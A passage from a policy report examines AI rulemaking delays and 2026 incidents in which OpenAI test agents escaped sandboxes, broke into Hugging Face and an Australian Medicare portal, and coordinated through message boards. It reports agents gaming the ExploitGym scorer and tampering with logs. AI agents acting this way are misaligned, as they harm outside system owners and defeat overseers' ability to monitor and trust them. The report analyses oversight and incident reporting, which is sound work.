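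| Canada's AIDA | Introduced, June 2022 | Died in January 2025 | Two and a half years, with no law |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Request, May 2023 | Planned for the end of 2026 | About three and a half years |

The Code of Practice was quick by these standards, but AI models changed considerably during the drafting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A table Epoch published in 2026 appears to list five models that set a new record between the opening meeting and the final text. The drafting took 283 days, so a new record came about every eight weeks on average. At that rate, two of the five records would have been set in the four months between the third draft and the final text, when the wider public could no longer comment. OpenAI's GPT-5 set another record four weeks after the chairs finished.

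The count shows participants were commenting on rules for models that newer ones would soon overtake. A code that named particular tests, or set limits based on what the best model could do in October 2024, might have been out of date by the time it was published.

The number of records does not show how much more dangerous the models became. A record may reflect a large improvement or a tiny one, and the index measures general ability, which can rise without any change in a model's usefulness for making weapons. The total also depends on which models Epoch tested and on the start and end dates, since counting one more release near either date would raise it by a fifth.

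A new record does not necessarily make a rule obsolete either. The code requires companies to assess each new model, so it covers the sixth record-holder as well as the first. Changes in how models work can matter more. OpenAI's o1, which set one of the records in December 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, so some of its ability comes from computing power used after training. The AI Act's threshold for training computation does not measure that well.

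### Three causes of delay

Consensus takes time, especially when experts from many countries and professions are working on a subject with few established methods. This seems to have caused much of the delay to the European standards. More staff might have helped, but would not have settled disagreements about what the standards should cover.

The order of the steps was a separate problem. The EU set a start date in law before the standards it relied on existed. Requesting the standards earlier would not have fully solved this, because the Commission had already sent its request before the Act was final and then had to amend it. Canada's government introduced its bill before consulting on it and left the main definition for later. Even a fast consultation would have come too late to influence the bill's basic design.

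Finally, nobody had authority over the whole timetable. The European Parliament and the member states set the AI Act's dates, national governments name the enforcement authorities, and CEN and CENELEC plan their own work. The Commission can request a standard but cannot make the experts agree. The Omnibus requires the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are ready in time, although the Commission only partly controls that work. In Canada, the consultation timetable no longer mattered once the Canadian Parliament's session ended.

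These causes need different remedies. Even if the standards had arrived on time, some countries would still have had no authority for companies to deal with. The Commission was also late with its own guidance on high-risk systems, which it fully controlled, so giving one body more power would not have prevented every delay.

### What governments have tried

An interim code has the best record so far, since the Code of Practice was ready before the duties it covers began. A code for high-risk systems would probably take longer to write, because it would have to serve thousands of companies in areas as different as hiring and policing. The Omnibus also removes the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity throughout the EU.

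The Commission could also have adopted common specifications in place of the missing standards. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Euronews that it might consider temporary alternatives. But the Omnibus lists common specifications as late too, so this fallback did not prevent the postponement.

Delegated rules let officials change details without a new statute. The Commission can amend the AI Act's computing threshold this way, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. That final stage is usually shorter than the eight months the Omnibus took, although the Commission must consult experts first. The Commission has apparently not yet changed the threshold, so the number already in the Act still applies. AIDA had no default for its central definition, so it could not have worked until the regulations appeared.

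Postponing a duty or its penalties, as South Korea did with its grace period, gives companies time but delays protection for the public. The EU has so far not postponed the duties in its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. In July 2026 the Commission drafted a two-month extension only for the bodies writing the law's standards, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore have less time to prepare, but buyers should get the protection on schedule.

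There is little evidence yet on fixed review dates. The first yearly reports under the American state laws are not due until 2027 or later. In the EU, the Commission must regularly review the AI Act's list of banned practices. The Omnibus added AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but these bans did not come from a scheduled review. Parliament and the member states were already negotiating the Omnibus and added the bans to the Commission's proposal.

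Deadlines seem to work better when missing them has a consequence. The chairs of the Code of Practice missed their legal deadline but finished before the Commission could impose its own rules. The duties for general-purpose models began on the same day the Commission gained that power, so the threat of imposed rules may not have been the main reason the chairs finished by then. The Omnibus contains no similar fallback if the standards for high-risk systems are late again.

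## Did the arrangements work together when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

The arrangements worked together only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and it briefed the European Commission before telling the public. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered that intrusion in August but waited four weeks before emailing the agency that runs the portal. While the agents were running, only OpenAI staff could have switched them off, and no regulator or outside auditor appears to have had any warning.

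### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and use security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the public internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents found ways out and went to Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

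| Date, 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet and left messages for one another on an internal server | An internal team noticed some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses |
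| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, and agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect the new escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an unknown party |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI shut down ExploitGym |
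| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public learned whose agents they were |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts in time, but the important information did not reach the people in charge. On 27 June, responders linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. Restarting on 7 July was defensible if the problem was an ordinary software flaw, because engineers had just repaired it. But OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the message board existed, and they soon built another.

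Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. The company largely concedes this, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its Safety and Security Committee could have required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI does not say when the committee heard about the alerts.

The law also did not require OpenAI to warn anyone outside the company about these early events. The server takeover that responders found on 5 July was almost a textbook near-miss, and the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice had made reporting near-misses optional during drafting. A report that day would probably have come too late to prevent the attack, but a report on the events of May or June would have given officials several weeks to ask questions.

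Hugging Face contributed more than any public authority at this stage. It contained the attack and published what it knew without waiting to learn who was responsible. When OpenAI called about the stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation, so the two companies could make the connection within hours.

### What the outside evaluators could examine

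OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions.

They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), whose summary of the investigation has the same title, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could have discovered this itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the findings.

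OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, or anything OpenAI did after 13 July. The evaluators could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but had no mandate to judge whether managers should have stopped the tests earlier.

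METR has since called for fuller independent investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company's records, whereas OpenAI voluntarily granted six days.

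### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was doing ordinary research on medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. The main record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes their contents, and the table adds two events from other accounts.

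| Date, 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up a joint committee on AI, unaware of the intrusion |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it |
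| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all been told |
| 6 October | The parliamentary committee questions OpenAI |

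*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of the committee's creation. Antena 3's *OpenAI a folosit AI ca să scrie emailul*, a Romanian account of Guardian Australia's reporting, describes the September meeting.

The agency heard about the intrusion 83 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling Australia. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or by Services Australia, which had not detected the agent either.

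Australian officials then added a smaller delay. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and more than a week passed before the national bodies responsible for cyber security and AI safety knew about it. OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the delay. The company described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information, so a hurried reader might have taken the message for a routine tip.

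### What the Australian hearing established

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to tell people even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen it as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

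His first reason has some merit, because a false alarm wastes an agency's time. But the agency needed little detail to start checking its own server, and could have done so while OpenAI continued its analysis. The second reason explains the choice of inbox better than it explains the four-week delay.

The committee could not order OpenAI to do anything, but it got useful answers on the public record. Later reporting contradicted one of them. Kwon told members he did not think staff had used AI to write the email, though he offered to check. Guardian Australia reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, and that people had reviewed the final version.

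OpenAI has since acted faster in at least one case, telling the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon attributed this to real-time monitoring of models in training. But OpenAI was already under heavy public pressure, so the case is weak evidence of how it would act without that pressure.

### Which reporting duties applied?

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
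|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
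| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A "serious incident", such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Serious incidents, expressly including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
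| Australia, Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the data | Unauthorised access to personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after an assessment of up to 30 days | Information Commissioner and the people affected |
| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The operator of a critical asset | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 or 72 hours, depending on the impact | Australian Signals Directorate |

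**California.** SB-53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. On the known facts, neither intrusion injured anyone or came near the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The agents' attempt to tamper with logs in July might count as deceiving OpenAI, but the company would have had to report it only if the attempt showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report would then have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its models. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one. The Medicare intrusion seems to fall outside SB-53.

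European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins of its own, had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have contacted the Commission within about a day of finding the connection to Hugging Face, well within the code's five-day limit. It also filed a formal report with the AI Office, though the date of that report is less clear.

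Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the Act itself required that report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the Hugging Face incident had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. Hennis (2026), writing for a training company in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even the Hugging Face incident had to be reported.

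The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves a gap because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, strengthens the case that OpenAI had a duty to report. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office under Article 55.

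OpenAI did not report two other incidents to the AI Office. In one, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and described the agents' tasks as harmless. In the other, agents turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticised the company for keeping quiet about the wiki incident for weeks.

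A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. Unless officials publish examples, a developer that is unsure whether an incident is serious enough has an incentive to decide that it is not.

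People whose systems an agent has damaged have no dedicated channel to the AI Office either. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Having a damaged system would not by itself qualify the owner of the German wiki for the channels for whistleblowers and downstream companies, so the owner would have to write to the office informally.

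**Australia.** Neither Australian law in the table required OpenAI to report the breach. Both place the duty on whoever holds the data or runs the asset, which makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report the crime. In this case, OpenAI knew of the breach first, while Services Australia was unaware of it. Even after Services Australia learned of the breach, it probably had no duty to report it under the Privacy Act, because there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

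### A rare accident or a predictable one?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks in the test were impossible to solve as intended, the models were unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI also says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In its follow-up tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

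California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety, and counted 80 known incidents. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The two totals may measure different things, because one incident can affect several organisations, but either total makes it hard to treat the July attack as a one-off. The intrusions are a tiny fraction of the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, but a company that runs agents on that scale has to plan for rare behaviour.

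The decision of 27 June is better evidence for Bonta's criticism than the number of incidents. Staff knew that agents under test were scanning the internal network and let the test continue. One on-call decision does not prove that the whole company neglected safety, but OpenAI had no clear rule requiring staff to refer the question to someone more senior. It is now writing a protocol that will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

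Other critics objected to how people described the incident. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that calling models "rogue" confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task the AI was told to do. Her point is useful for regulators because it directs attention to the people who designed the test and the sandbox. David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objected to praising OpenAI for its candour. But punishing disclosure more harshly than silence would be a mistake, because other developers will be watching how the public and officials treat a company that discloses an incident.

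### Inquiries and proposed rules up to December 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the complaint accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public. Neither account mentions SB 53. Bonta may have chosen older and broader laws because SB 53 covers so little harm short of a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

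The Federal Trade Commission is conducting a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which an official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

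In Europe, the AI Office followed up by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about breaches of containment. Australia's government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. It has also been considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke Australian law. That may be hard to establish, because computer crimes generally depend on a person's intent, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agent to break in. By early December, no authority appeared to have found that OpenAI had breached a reporting duty.

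Some of the proposed changes would fill the gaps in the table. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face case, but it might not cover the German wiki, where agents took over the site without necessarily exposing anything confidential.

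On 4 September, without waiting for amendments, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They presented the pact as an addition to legislation and said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The White House accord later that month set no agreed pace.

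Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and may introduce a wider AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI told the parliamentary committee it would welcome compulsory reporting, and a British parliamentary committee also wants it. The Medicare case suggests that the new rule should cover intrusions that injure nobody, apply to the developer as well as the victim, and name a national authority that must receive the report. If the rule required only that a developer inform the affected organisation, OpenAI's email to the public tip inbox might have complied.
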